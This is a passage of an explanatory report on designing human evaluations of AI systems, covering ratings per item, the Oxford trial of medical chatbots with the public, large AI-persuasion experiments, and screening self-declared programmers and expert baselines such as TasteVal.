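In the invented example, the worst design collects 100 ratings for each of ten items. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers with a fixed budget can do better with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings for each. The results differ because the formula is about a system's average score, while the simulations tested how closely a system reproduces human answers item by item.

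Homan and colleagues began with seven datasets of human ratings, most of them about toxic, abusive or hateful text (DICES was not among them). They fitted statistical distributions to the ratings and used these to simulate human ratings for any number of items and raters, along with answers from two imaginary AI models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the humans, and model B did the same with some added distortion. Because model A was better by construction, the researchers could check which combinations of items and ratings allowed a significance test to detect the difference.

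The main measure was the gap between a model's average answer and the average human rating on each item. With 1,000 items, a study needed at least 25 ratings per item to tell the models apart on this measure. For one set of toxicity ratings and a moderate distortion, the smallest sufficient total was 2,000 ratings, with 100 ratings for each of 20 comments. This minimum varied widely between datasets. At the same distortion, tweets about Brexit required 100,000 ratings, while one collection of hate-speech ratings required 4,000 and did best with ten per comment.

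Single ratings work badly for comparing how closely models match the spread of human opinion. Suppose 60% of people find a conversation unsafe. A model that labels it unsafe 60% of the time matches the human split exactly, but agrees with a randomly chosen rater only 52% of the time. A model that labels it safe or unsafe at random, with equal probability, agrees 50% of the time, so one rating can hardly separate the two models. With 100 human ratings and 100 answers from each model, the first model's split will be closer to the human split about three times in four, even with only this one conversation.

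In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the method to categorical answers, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They tested totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with one to 500 ratings per item, on five datasets, including DICES-350. When noise made up 30% of model B's answer distribution, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure. The best number of ratings per item was usually above ten.

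These budgets can leave very few items. For DICES, 500 ratings were enough on total variation, a measure that compares the whole spread of answers. The test gave its clearest result with 80 ratings per conversation, which means only about six conversations. With the same budget and measure, however, the confidence interval was narrowest with seven ratings per conversation. A researcher who wants to know how much better model A is may therefore need a different design from one who only wants to know whether it is better.

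Neither study collected new ratings to check its recommendations. Homan and colleagues had to assume what the spread of 100 ratings would look like, because most of the datasets they used had only three to six ratings per item. DICES is valuable here because it shows how more than 100 real people disagreed about the same conversation.

### Tracking each rater across conversations

Both sets of simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In DICES-350, the same people rated all 350 conversations, and a strict rater was probably strict on many of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, kept track of who gave each rating and found that the earlier approach made results look more certain than they were.

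The real DICES ratings were resampled in two ways. Both methods first drew conversations at random, with repeats allowed. One then drew a new group of raters for each conversation, which broke the link between one person's ratings of different conversations. The other drew a single group of raters and used their ratings for every conversation, so a strict rater affected the results for all of them.

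With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on two of the eight measures when the simulation tracked raters. One of the two compares the shares of each answer. The simulation included no more than 100 ratings per conversation, so the best number on these measures could be higher. On accuracy, which compares majority votes, the best number remained 40, but the evidence became weaker.

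The effect was larger when the two models were harder to tell apart. With 20% of model B's answers altered at random instead of 30%, the number of ratings needed to compare answer shares rose from 1,000 to 2,500 once the simulation tracked raters. For accuracy, 25,000 ratings had seemed enough without tracking, but even 50,000 were too few with it.

This follows from the variance formula, because when each person rates many items, differences in strictness average out only by adding people, not by collecting more ratings from each person. In the simulation that tracked raters, going from 40 to 100 ratings per conversation also raised the number of raters from 40 to 100, so part of the benefit of more ratings per conversation probably comes from having more raters. A study can also get more raters by giving each person fewer items.

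### When more items are the better purchase

If the result is an average score and the study already has enough distinct raters, more items are usually better than more ratings per item. In the invented example, 1,000 items with one rating each gave the smallest standard error. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that, with a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. That comparison did not test large panels of raters.

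The same is often true when a study uses only the majority answer for each item. In one of the 2025 simulations, based on toxicity ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with 2,500 items and one rating each, but in only 41% with 25 items and 100 ratings each. Pandita and colleagues explain that the most common answer becomes more stable as the number of answers grows, which hides the worse model's noise and brings its accuracy closer to the better model's. When the models were compared on total variation instead, the better model came out ahead in 86% of runs with single ratings, 77% with ten ratings per item and 87% with 250, so a medium-sized panel did worse than either extreme.

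Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, use these results to recommend adding items to test whether a model matches the majority, and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They also say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for reliable results. This advice applies mainly to subjective questions. If nearly everyone gives the same answer to an item, a second rating adds little, and the money is better spent on another item.

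A study that makes claims about many kinds of conversation also needs many items. About 7% of the conversations in DICES-350 are about medical topics. With 1,000 ratings and 100 per conversation, a study could cover only ten conversations, and a random ten would have roughly an even chance of including no medical ones. Such a study could measure disagreement about its ten conversations very precisely and still miss dangerous medical advice from the chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues note that even their 1,340 conversations could be considered few.

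### What published evaluations report

Most published studies use far fewer than 100 raters. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers at major language-processing conferences describe human evaluations of longer AI-generated texts. They read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 themselves and used an AI model to label more than 1,800 others. The figures below come from the 284.

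| Reported in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any demographic information about raters | 71% |
| Any information about the recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

These figures are on the high side, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however vague. The readers sometimes disagreed about what a paper reported. In a final training round, they matched the lead authors' answers on 81% of yes-or-no questions.

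Among papers that gave the numbers, the median was three raters and 170 items. If three people each rated all 170 items, with the variances from the invented example, the standard error would be 0.32, and differences between raters would make up about 95% of the variance. Doubling the number of items would barely change the standard error, while doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 0.23.

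Papers often give few details about their raters. Of the papers that gave some demographic details, 48% mentioned education, but only 12% mentioned gender and 9% the country where raters lived. Half of these papers reported recruiting experts in the relevant field, 31% used students, and in 13% the authors rated texts themselves. "Expert" is the authors' own description, and most papers in the review do not name the platform, which makes it harder to judge how those experts came to take part.

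## Members of the public seeking medical advice from chatbots: the Oxford trial

Researchers can test a chatbot that gives medical advice to the public without recruiting experts, who are scarce on recruitment platforms. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific to find out whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They published the study as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

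The target population is adults who might describe their symptoms to a chatbot when no doctor is available. One in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month, according to a 2024 survey cited in the trial's paper. Prolific's surplus of AI users matters less here than in a survey of public opinion, because people who ask chatbots for medical advice are also online and willing to use AI. The trial still excluded people who do not speak English, and its sample probably includes few people who are very frail or seriously ill.

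### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Laypeople then decided what to do, as they would at home.

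Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and could ask it as many questions as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

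### Recruitment, exclusions and sample size

The trial ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024 and paid each participant £2.25. Bean and colleagues used Prolific to match each group's demographics to the UK's. They based the sample size on the smallest number of people that would give enough demographic coverage, although their supplement also includes a power analysis. They originally planned for 300 people per group, each completing two scenarios.

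The researchers changed their plan because of technical faults. They replaced 98 people in the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups because the chatbot had failed to respond, and 13 who had ended up in more than one group. They then collected responses until each group had 600, with at most two from any one person. The final groups had between 301 and 343 people.

Another 493 people started but did not finish. Of these, 392 left during the opening questionnaire, before they had seen a scenario or a chatbot, so their departure could change who was in the sample but not the comparison between groups. The other 101 left later: 26 from the GPT-4o group, 30 from Llama 3, 25 from Command R+ and 20 from the control group. They were about 7% of those who completed the questionnaire, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups. The groups may still have lost different kinds of people, but with so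 few departures the effect on the results is probably small. Evidently few people left because they were told to do without a chatbot, whereas some experts who rely on AI refuse to join a study that might forbid it.

### What the chatbots knew and what people took from them

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
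|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot mentions a relevant condition to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone: chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which corresponds to a rate roughly 13 percentage points higher.

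The middle row of the table helps show where accuracy was lost. Some was lost before the chatbot gave its advice, because participants left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that the opening message was incomplete in 16, and that the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. More accuracy was lost after the advice. Chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, but participants left it out of their answers about half the time. They had to choose among an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, only 34% of which were correct.

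Small differences in wording could also affect the chatbot's advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in their choice of action. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were correct, and when participants chose wrongly, they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than the result on conditions. With 600 independent responses per group, the 95% interval for each comparison extends about 5.6 percentage points either side of the observed difference, so the trial could have missed a benefit or harm of a few points.

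An AI model playing the patient would have been a poor substitute for these participants. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o act out the scenarios and consult the same three chatbots, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to the human participants' scores, so researchers could not have used it to predict which scenarios people would struggle with.

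### Two responses from one person

The statistical tests treat the 600 responses in each group as independent, and the methods describe no adjustment for people who responded twice. The totals imply that 1,102 people gave two responses and 196 gave one. Someone who is good at describing symptoms will probably do well on both scenarios, so their second response adds less information than a new person's would.

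If everyone gives two responses, and the correlation between them is r, then

actual variance = variance assuming independence × (1 + r)

If the correlation between a participant's two responses is 0.3, the interval for the odds ratio widens from 1.45–2.13 to about 1.41–2.19. In the worst case, when the second response always repeats the first, it widens to about 1.34–2.31. The interval is still above 1, so the control group's advantage remains under any plausible correction.

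The trial used only ten scenarios, and correcting for repeated responses would not address that limitation. All four groups faced the same scenarios, so their difficulty does not favour any group, but chatbots may help more with some conditions than others. Bean and colleagues note that results could differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms. Recruiting more participants would not show whether they do, because that depends on which scenarios are tested.

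### What random assignment protects

Everyone in the trial had chosen to join Prolific and to take the study. Random assignment spreads the traits linked to this self-selection evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences. If Prolific participants are unusually good at searching the web, for example, each group should have about the same share of good searchers. The difference in results between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of the chatbots' effect on these participants.

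The effect on the target population can still differ, because the groups that gain most from a chatbot may be more common in the sample than outside it. The average effect in a sample is the sum of each group's share multiplied by the effect on that group, and the same holds for the population. Subtracting one from the other gives

sample effect − population effect = sum over groups of (sample share − population share) × effect on that group

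In the earlier invented population, frequent users are 63% of the panel and 30% of the public. If a chatbot raises frequent users' scores by 10 points and does nothing for anyone else, a trial on the panel will show an average gain of 6.3 points, but the true gain is 3.0. If everyone gains 10 points, the trial will show the true gain however unrepresentative the sample is. The trial result can even have the wrong sign. If frequent users gain 10 points and everyone else loses 5, the trial will show an average gain of about 4.5 points, but the public loses 0.5 points on average.

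This requirement is weaker than the one a survey has to meet. If frequent users score 20 points higher than other people both with and without a chatbot, that gap does not bias the estimated effect. The estimate can be biased only if the chatbot changes frequent users' scores by a different amount than other people's. Like weighting, the formula assumes that frequent users on the platform gain as much as frequent users elsewhere.

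By the same formula, with the invented shares, the 13-point loss in the Oxford sample would correspond to no effect in the population only if chatbots lowered frequent users' scores by about 28 points and raised everyone else's by about 12. People who use chatbots every week would have to be far worse at getting medical advice from them than people who rarely do. The opposite seems more likely, and in that case the public would lose more than the sample did. However, if the public is worse than Prolific participants at finding reliable medical websites, it has more to gain from a chatbot.

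### Do effects carry over from volunteers?

Political scientists have tested this by running the same experiments on different samples. Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues (2015) compared the results of 20 experiments on Mechanical Turk with those from a population-based sample of Americans, and found many of the effects were similar. This could be because effects vary little from person to person, or because they vary in ways unrelated to who joins a platform.

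Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) looked for the reason in 27 pairs of original experiments and replications, with about 100,000 responses in total. They estimated effects separately for demographic and political groups and found that, with some exceptions, the groups responded similarly. When effects are this uniform, every term in the sum above is multiplied by nearly the same number, and the terms cancel.

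This is good evidence for survey experiments like those in the 2018 comparison, which typically asked people to read something and then give an opinion. Using a chatbot is more like a skill, and people's gains may depend on how well they have learned it. The comparison also did not group people by experience with AI, the trait that most separates Prolific's pool from the public. Effects that agree in direction can still differ in size, which matters when a health service has to decide whether a benefit is worth the cost.

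Researchers could use the Oxford trial's data to check whether chatbots affect experienced and inexperienced users differently, since Bean and colleagues asked participants about their use of AI and have published the data. But a difference in effect between two groups is much harder to measure than an average effect. If half the participants were experienced, and all three chatbot groups were combined, the effects on the two halves would have to differ by about 13 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

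### Acting out an illness

Participants in the trial described symptoms from a written scenario rather than their own, so they could not answer follow-up questions about anything the scenario left out. They also had little reason to worry, whereas someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more fully, or panic and describe it less well. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting patients at risk and to give everyone problems with known answers.

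In *SymptomAI*, a Google study by Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), participants described their own symptoms instead of acting out a patient's. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app each talked to one of five versions of a chatbot, assigned at random. One version answered whatever the user asked. The other four interviewed the user, asking either a set of standard medical questions or questions the chatbot chose itself. Afterwards, the researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with what a clinician had told the participant.

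The interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average than the version that let users lead the conversation. This fits the Oxford finding that people omit important symptoms, and suggests that acting was not the only cause of those omissions. It also suggests that chatbots could help by asking for missing details, so that they rely less on users to know what matters.

The Fitbit study does not show that the public would make better decisions. It measured whether the right diagnosis was on the chatbot's list, which is closer to the middle row of the table above than to the participants' final answers. In the Oxford trial, about half of the chatbots' correct suggestions were missing from those final answers. The Fitbit study also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether people would have done as well with a search engine.

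Self-selection took a different form here, because the chatbot's accuracy is known only for participants who had sought care and answered the survey. Only 1,228, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Breda and colleagues found that these 1,228 differed little from the other participants in age, gender, weight or type of illness. They also collected symptoms and diagnoses from 1,509 people on a general US panel run by Toluna, where accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% among Fitbit users. The mix of illnesses was quite different, so the similar accuracy is reassuring. But the panel is also a commercial source of participants and may share some of the same biases.

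### Practised participants and Prolific's support

If practice with online tasks makes people on Prolific better than the public at getting advice from a chatbot, their poor results are even more worrying. But practice can also lead to haste. Someone who wants to finish a £2.25 study quickly may send a chatbot one short message, whereas a sick person would keep asking questions. Haste would also worsen the control group's results, so it explains the gap between the groups only if it harms chatbot conversations more than web searches. That is possible, because a search engine returns a full page on headaches for a single word, while a chatbot's answer depends more on what the user has typed.

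Prolific supported the work of Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior authors. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots on real users before release, which would benefit Prolific because it supplies such users. According to the paper, its funders had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. The researchers also registered their design and analysis plan in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the comparison between groups. Prolific still has an interest in the recommendation, but the argument for user testing rests on a 60-point gap between the models alone and the people using them, which other researchers can check in the published data.

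### Newer models and later trials

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were current in 2024 and are now several generations old. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that people using them would necessarily do better. One of the trial's co-authors says in *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi, that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain.

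Better medical knowledge alone could not have helped much in this trial, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. Newer models could help by asking better questions and by making their main advice harder to miss. The Fitbit study suggests that better questions can help, since all five versions ran on Google's Gemini and instructions to lead an interview were enough to raise accuracy. The Oxford percentages describe three chatbots from 2024, so a new trial is needed to learn how people fare with a current one.

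Researchers in Wuhan have run a larger comparison with newer models. Their registry entry, which Syfrah (2025) reproduces, describes a trial that enrolled 6,360 people in mainland China and was completed in July 2025. Participants read one of 48 scenarios, gave an initial answer, then consulted DeepSeek's V3 model, its R1 model or a search engine and answered again. The initial answer lets the researchers see how much each person improved, and the 48 scenarios cover far more medical situations than the Oxford trial's ten. The entry gives no results.

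The Wuhan trial's rules for including participants could limit how widely its results apply and bias the comparison between its groups. It recruited only people with a good record on Credamo, a Chinese survey platform, including an acceptance rate of at least 80% on earlier surveys. It also excluded anyone who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group or 360 seconds in the chatbot group, so a person who took five minutes would count only in the search group. Chatbot conversations may take longer, in which case the two limits remove equally careless people. If they don't, the chatbot group loses more of its hasty participants, and the groups are no longer comparable despite random assignment.

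Google has also begun testing AI with people who are preparing for a real appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares three versions of an assistant in the Google Health app. The versions share one interface and differ only in the instructions given to the model. Like the Fitbit study, it can therefore show which version works best, but not whether patients would do better without any of them. A trial could test that by giving real patients either a current chatbot or, like Oxford's control group, their usual sources.

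### What 76,977 participants buy

Studies can recruit much larger samples when the participants can be ordinary adults. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 crowdworkers in the UK, about 59 times as many as in the Oxford trial. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

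With this many participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could vary several things at once, including the model, its training and its style of argument, across 707 political issues. Instructions to supply facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

The sample was also large enough for the researchers to measure very small effects. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). With 1,298 participants and the same design, that interval would have run from about −1.2 to 2.0 points, and the researchers could not have told whether personal information helped, harmed or made no difference. With the larger sample, they could tell that the effect was real but small, which matters to anyone worried about AI systems that tailor propaganda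 to each voter.

It does not show that the effect is the same size among the public. If personal information made a difference only to frequent users, the same invented shares of frequent users would give an effect of about 0.20 points in the population, just outside the reported interval. A trial of 1,298 people would have had an interval wide enough to include 0.20.

Large samples can help with this problem indirectly by showing whether effects vary between groups. With 59 times as many people, the Oxford trial would have had a good chance of detecting a difference in effect between experienced and inexperienced users as small as about 1.7 points, rather than 13. If the effects differed, researchers could weight them by each group's share of the population, and if they were equal, the mix of users would not matter.

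Neither approach reaches people who would never start such a conversation. Participants in the persuasion experiments needed only two turns to earn their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the discussions engaging. It may also reflect who signs up for paid online studies, and voters who close the chat after one message will not see the later messages that might have persuaded them.

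## Finding real experts: programmers on Prolific and researchers in TasteVal

Studies of the general public can recruit thousands of people in days, because almost any adult qualifies. Studies of programmers or AI researchers have to find people who qualify and then check that they have the expertise they claim. Software engineering researchers often recruit on Prolific and test everyone who claims to program. TasteVal, a test of how well AI systems design experiments, instead recruited 24 specialists and paid each for a week or two of work.

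### Self-declared programmers

Prolific's filters rely on what members say about themselves. Russo (2022), in *Recruiting Software Engineers on Prolific*, selected members who reported programming skills, knowledge of software development techniques and daily use of technology at work. They also needed an approval rate of at least 95%. In January 2022, more than 15,500 members met these conditions, roughly a tenth of the active pool. Russo then gave candidates a one-minute test with three multiple-choice questions and invited only those who answered all three correctly.

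Russo recommends taking such questions from *Do you really code?* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2021). Danilova and colleagues wrote 16 questions that should be easy for programmers and hard for everyone else, and tested them on 50 people they knew to be programmers and 100 people who were mostly not. One question showed a few lines of code that print "hello world" backwards and asked for the output. Of the known programmers, 94% got it right, compared with 7% of the others. Some questions worked badly. Almost a third of the programmers failed one on hexadecimal numbers, so a researcher who used it would have turned away real experts.

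Danilova and colleagues then tested 52 people who listed programming as a skill on Clickworker, a platform for small paid tasks. Of these, 42% gave fewer correct answers than the weakest of the known programmers. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 30% to 56%.

Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, needed people who could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. They filtered for programming skills and received 680 responses to a screening survey. A third of these contradicted the person's Prolific profile. Removing them and some careless answers left 428 people, of whom 206 said they programmed in Node.js. Only 55 of the 206 answered all seven test questions correctly.

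| Self-declared programmers | Number | Share who fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Qualtrics panel, earlier survey by Danilova and colleagues | 129 | 74% gave the wrong output for the "hello world" code |
| Clickworker, Danilova and colleagues | 52 | 42% scored below the weakest known programmer |
| Prolific, Reid and colleagues | 206 | 73% got at least one of seven questions wrong |

These people were not necessarily lying. Danilova and colleagues point out that someone who uses Excel or writes web pages in HTML may honestly report programming skills. Seven of the 52 on Clickworker later chose "I don't program" when asked about their level, although their profiles listed the skill. Reid and colleagues' test was also strict, because the last question required people to run code on their own computer, which a competent programmer might refuse to do for a survey that paid £0.35.

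### Why most claimants can be impostors

When experts are rare, even a low rate of false reporting can produce more impostors than experts. In this invented example, 2% of a pool of 10,000 people are experts. 95% of the experts say they are experts, and 5% of everyone else falsely claims to be. The researcher then gives those who claim expertise a test that 90% of experts and 10% of impostors pass.

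| | Experts | Others | Experts as share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Claim the expertise | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| Also pass the test | 171 | 49 | 78% |

Only one non-expert in 20 falsely claims the expertise, but non-experts outnumber experts by 49 to 1. In a pool of 10,000 people, 200 are experts and 9,800 are not. If 95% of the experts and 5% of the others claim the expertise, there are 190 true claims and 490 false ones. Experts are 9 times as likely to pass the test, so the ratio of experts to non-experts among claimants who pass is 171 to 49.

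The impostors can change a study's result. Suppose that 40% of experts and 70% of impostors approve of an AI tool. Measured approval would be 62% without the test and about 47% with it. A larger sample would not bring either figure closer to the experts' 40%.

A second test as good as the first would raise the experts' share to 97%, but only if impostors who passed the first were no more likely than other impostors to pass the second. That is doubtful, because someone who has found a way to look up one answer will probably look up the next.

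Researchers can also work backwards from a test's results to estimate how many claimants are real:

share of experts among claimants = (claimants' pass rate − impostors' pass rate) / (experts' pass rate − impostors' pass rate)

One of Danilova and colleagues' questions asked people to identify a function's parameter, the value it takes as input. The pass rate was 63% among Clickworker participants who said they could program, 100% among known programmers and 13% among the mostly non-programming group. This implies that about 58% of the Clickworker participants who said they could program actually could. The same calculation for the "hello world" question gives 45%. Both estimates assume that people who falsely claim to program do as badly as non-programmers in general. If they do slightly better, the true share is lower.

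### Screening when a chatbot knows the answers

Danilova and colleagues also tested how easily people could cheat. They offered 47 Clickworker members who had not claimed programming skills €2 for each correct answer and let them use the internet. About three quarters correctly described what a compiler does, compared with a third of the earlier group of non-programmers, who had no such incentive. But only about a quarter solved each of the two best questions, which showed a piece of code. In 2021, a definition was much easier to look up than the output of unfamiliar code.

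Impostors can now paste the code into a chatbot. Danilova and colleagues recommended time limits of 30 to 60 seconds on the definition questions, but a chatbot can answer within that time. If 60% of the impostors in the invented example passed the test instead of 10%, experts would be only 37% of those admitted, not much better than with no test.

For this reason, Alami, Zahedi and Ernst (2024), in *Are You a Real Software Engineer?*, recommend asking for written answers and reading each one. They had used this method in 2022 to recruit people from software teams on Prolific. Their screening survey asked candidates to discuss a formal definition of software quality, and they limited it to 50 people a day so that they had time to read every answer. Some candidates copied the question back or admitted that they knew nothing about it. The researchers kept 436 of 914 people, and a second study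 kept 480 of 1,000.

In a third study, candidates had to write a short function, explain three kinds of software testing and describe how they had helped a project succeed. The survey warned that the researchers would check for AI-generated answers. About 30% of people dropped out, and 197 of the 200 who submitted answers qualified. Alami and colleagues think that many impostors left when they saw the warning. That is plausible, but impostors with good chatbot answers could be among the 197. The researchers used ChatGPT to detect AI-generated text and, unlike Danilova and colleagues, did not test their procedure on known impostors. Some of those who left may have been busy engineers who did not want to write several answers for a small fee. If so, the screener made the sample more self-selected.

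Alami and other co-authors used a similar procedure in August 2024 for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), and 353 of 500 candidates qualified. Screening paid £0.50 and the follow-up interview paid £60. Good pay after screening gives real engineers a reason to take the test, but it also makes cheating more worthwhile.

Other recent studies still use closed questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey about open-source software, admitted only people who correctly answered all four of its screening questions, which came from Danilova and colleagues. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) asked three questions about simple code and two about experience with software security. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025) combined Russo's filters with basic programming questions and attention checks. A chatbot could answer most of these questions, so they now mainly exclude unqualified people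 who misunderstood the requirements or did not try to cheat.

Some studies do not test participants' skills. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 people about using chatbots in software work. They asked about participants' roles and experience, and removed contradictory, hurried or incomplete responses. *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (2026) targeted people with no more than two years in the industry, so it excluded 16 who described themselves as mid-level or senior. Both studies required participants to use chatbots at work, so eligible participants could easily have used one to answer the screening questions.

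Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by recruiting through channels that impostors rarely use. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) recruited through computing mailing lists and Slack channels at three universities, and through contacts at software companies. Such lists reach few non-programmers, but they also miss most programmers. Participants in the main experiment were 27 years old on average, and none was over 42.

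### Experts vetted by the platform

A middle option is for the platform to check people's expertise once and then offer the group to many researchers. Prolific advertises "credential-checked Experts" and "independent Expert verification", but does not explain in its advertising which credentials count, who checks them or how often the checks fail.

Prolific also calls its general members "verified participants", but that label does not mean they are experts like these. Alami and colleagues praised the platform's strict identity checks in 2024 but warned that it did not verify the skills people reported. An identity check can confirm that a participant is a real person without showing whether that person can program.

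Checking a degree or professional licence has an advantage over a quiz because a chatbot cannot pass the check on someone's behalf. It is also cheaper for each study when many studies share the cost. Researchers who use a vetted group can still include a few test questions and estimate the share of real experts with the formula above. Vetting cannot remove self-selection, since the platform can only check experts who have signed up.

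General participants are a poor substitute for experts when an AI system's score needs an expert comparison. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people through Prolific and gave them and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the same questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, individual participants were right 38% of the time and the model 68%. Xu and colleagues call these participants "naïve humans", so the 30-point gap does not measure how the model compares with scientists.

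### The 24 researchers in TasteVal

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wanted to compare AI systems with experienced AI researchers. Their benchmark measures how well a person or model chooses experiments and learns from the results. They keep the details of its eight tasks secret. A sample task they wrote but did not use involves choosing web pages in nine languages to train a small language model.

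Each participant, human or model, describes an experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent programs it, runs it and reports the results. The participant then plans the next experiment. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time.

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn first paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so an impostor would have found it very hard to go unnoticed.

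An average attempt cost $9,123, including computing and pay of $119 an hour. At that price, the 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots would have cost almost $12 million. Studies of this kind can therefore afford only a few experts for each task.

At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt on each became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Its final scores were also higher, but by a smaller margin. On a scale where a simple starting solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1, the model scored 1.14 (interval 1.01 to 1.31).

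### Why the best of several rises with their number

A baseline that takes the best human attempt depends on how many people try. With two people, the better score equals the average of their scores plus half the gap between them. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the better score is expected to be about 0.56σ above the mean.

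Suppose k people have attempted a task and one more person from the same group tries it. If there are no ties, each of the k + 1 people is equally likely to be the best, whatever the distribution of performance, so the newcomer fails to beat the previous best with probability k/(k + 1).

| People attempting the task | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the best beats one more person |
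|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |

TasteVal had an average of three experts per task and used the best expert's result as its baseline, which is roughly what someone in the top quarter of such a group would achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on most tasks and averaged the results. Comparing this average with the best expert's result sets a higher bar for the model than comparing it with the average expert's.

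With ten experts per task, the baseline would be about 0.7 standard deviations higher. A model that scored one standard deviation above the average expert would beat the typical best of three but lose to the typical best of ten. The difference could be large in TasteVal, because human performance varied widely. A claim that a model "exceeds the expert baseline" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many experts attempted each task.

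The best score in a small group also depends partly on luck. With three people and normally distributed scores, it has a standard deviation of 0.75σ, compared with 0.58σ for the group's average. TasteVal computes its intervals by resampling tasks and model runs while keeping each task's human baseline fixed. Resampling tasks captures some of the luck in who was recruited, because different people set the baseline on different tasks. The interval for Opus 5.5, whose lower end is only 1.15, does not show what would have happened with more experts per task.

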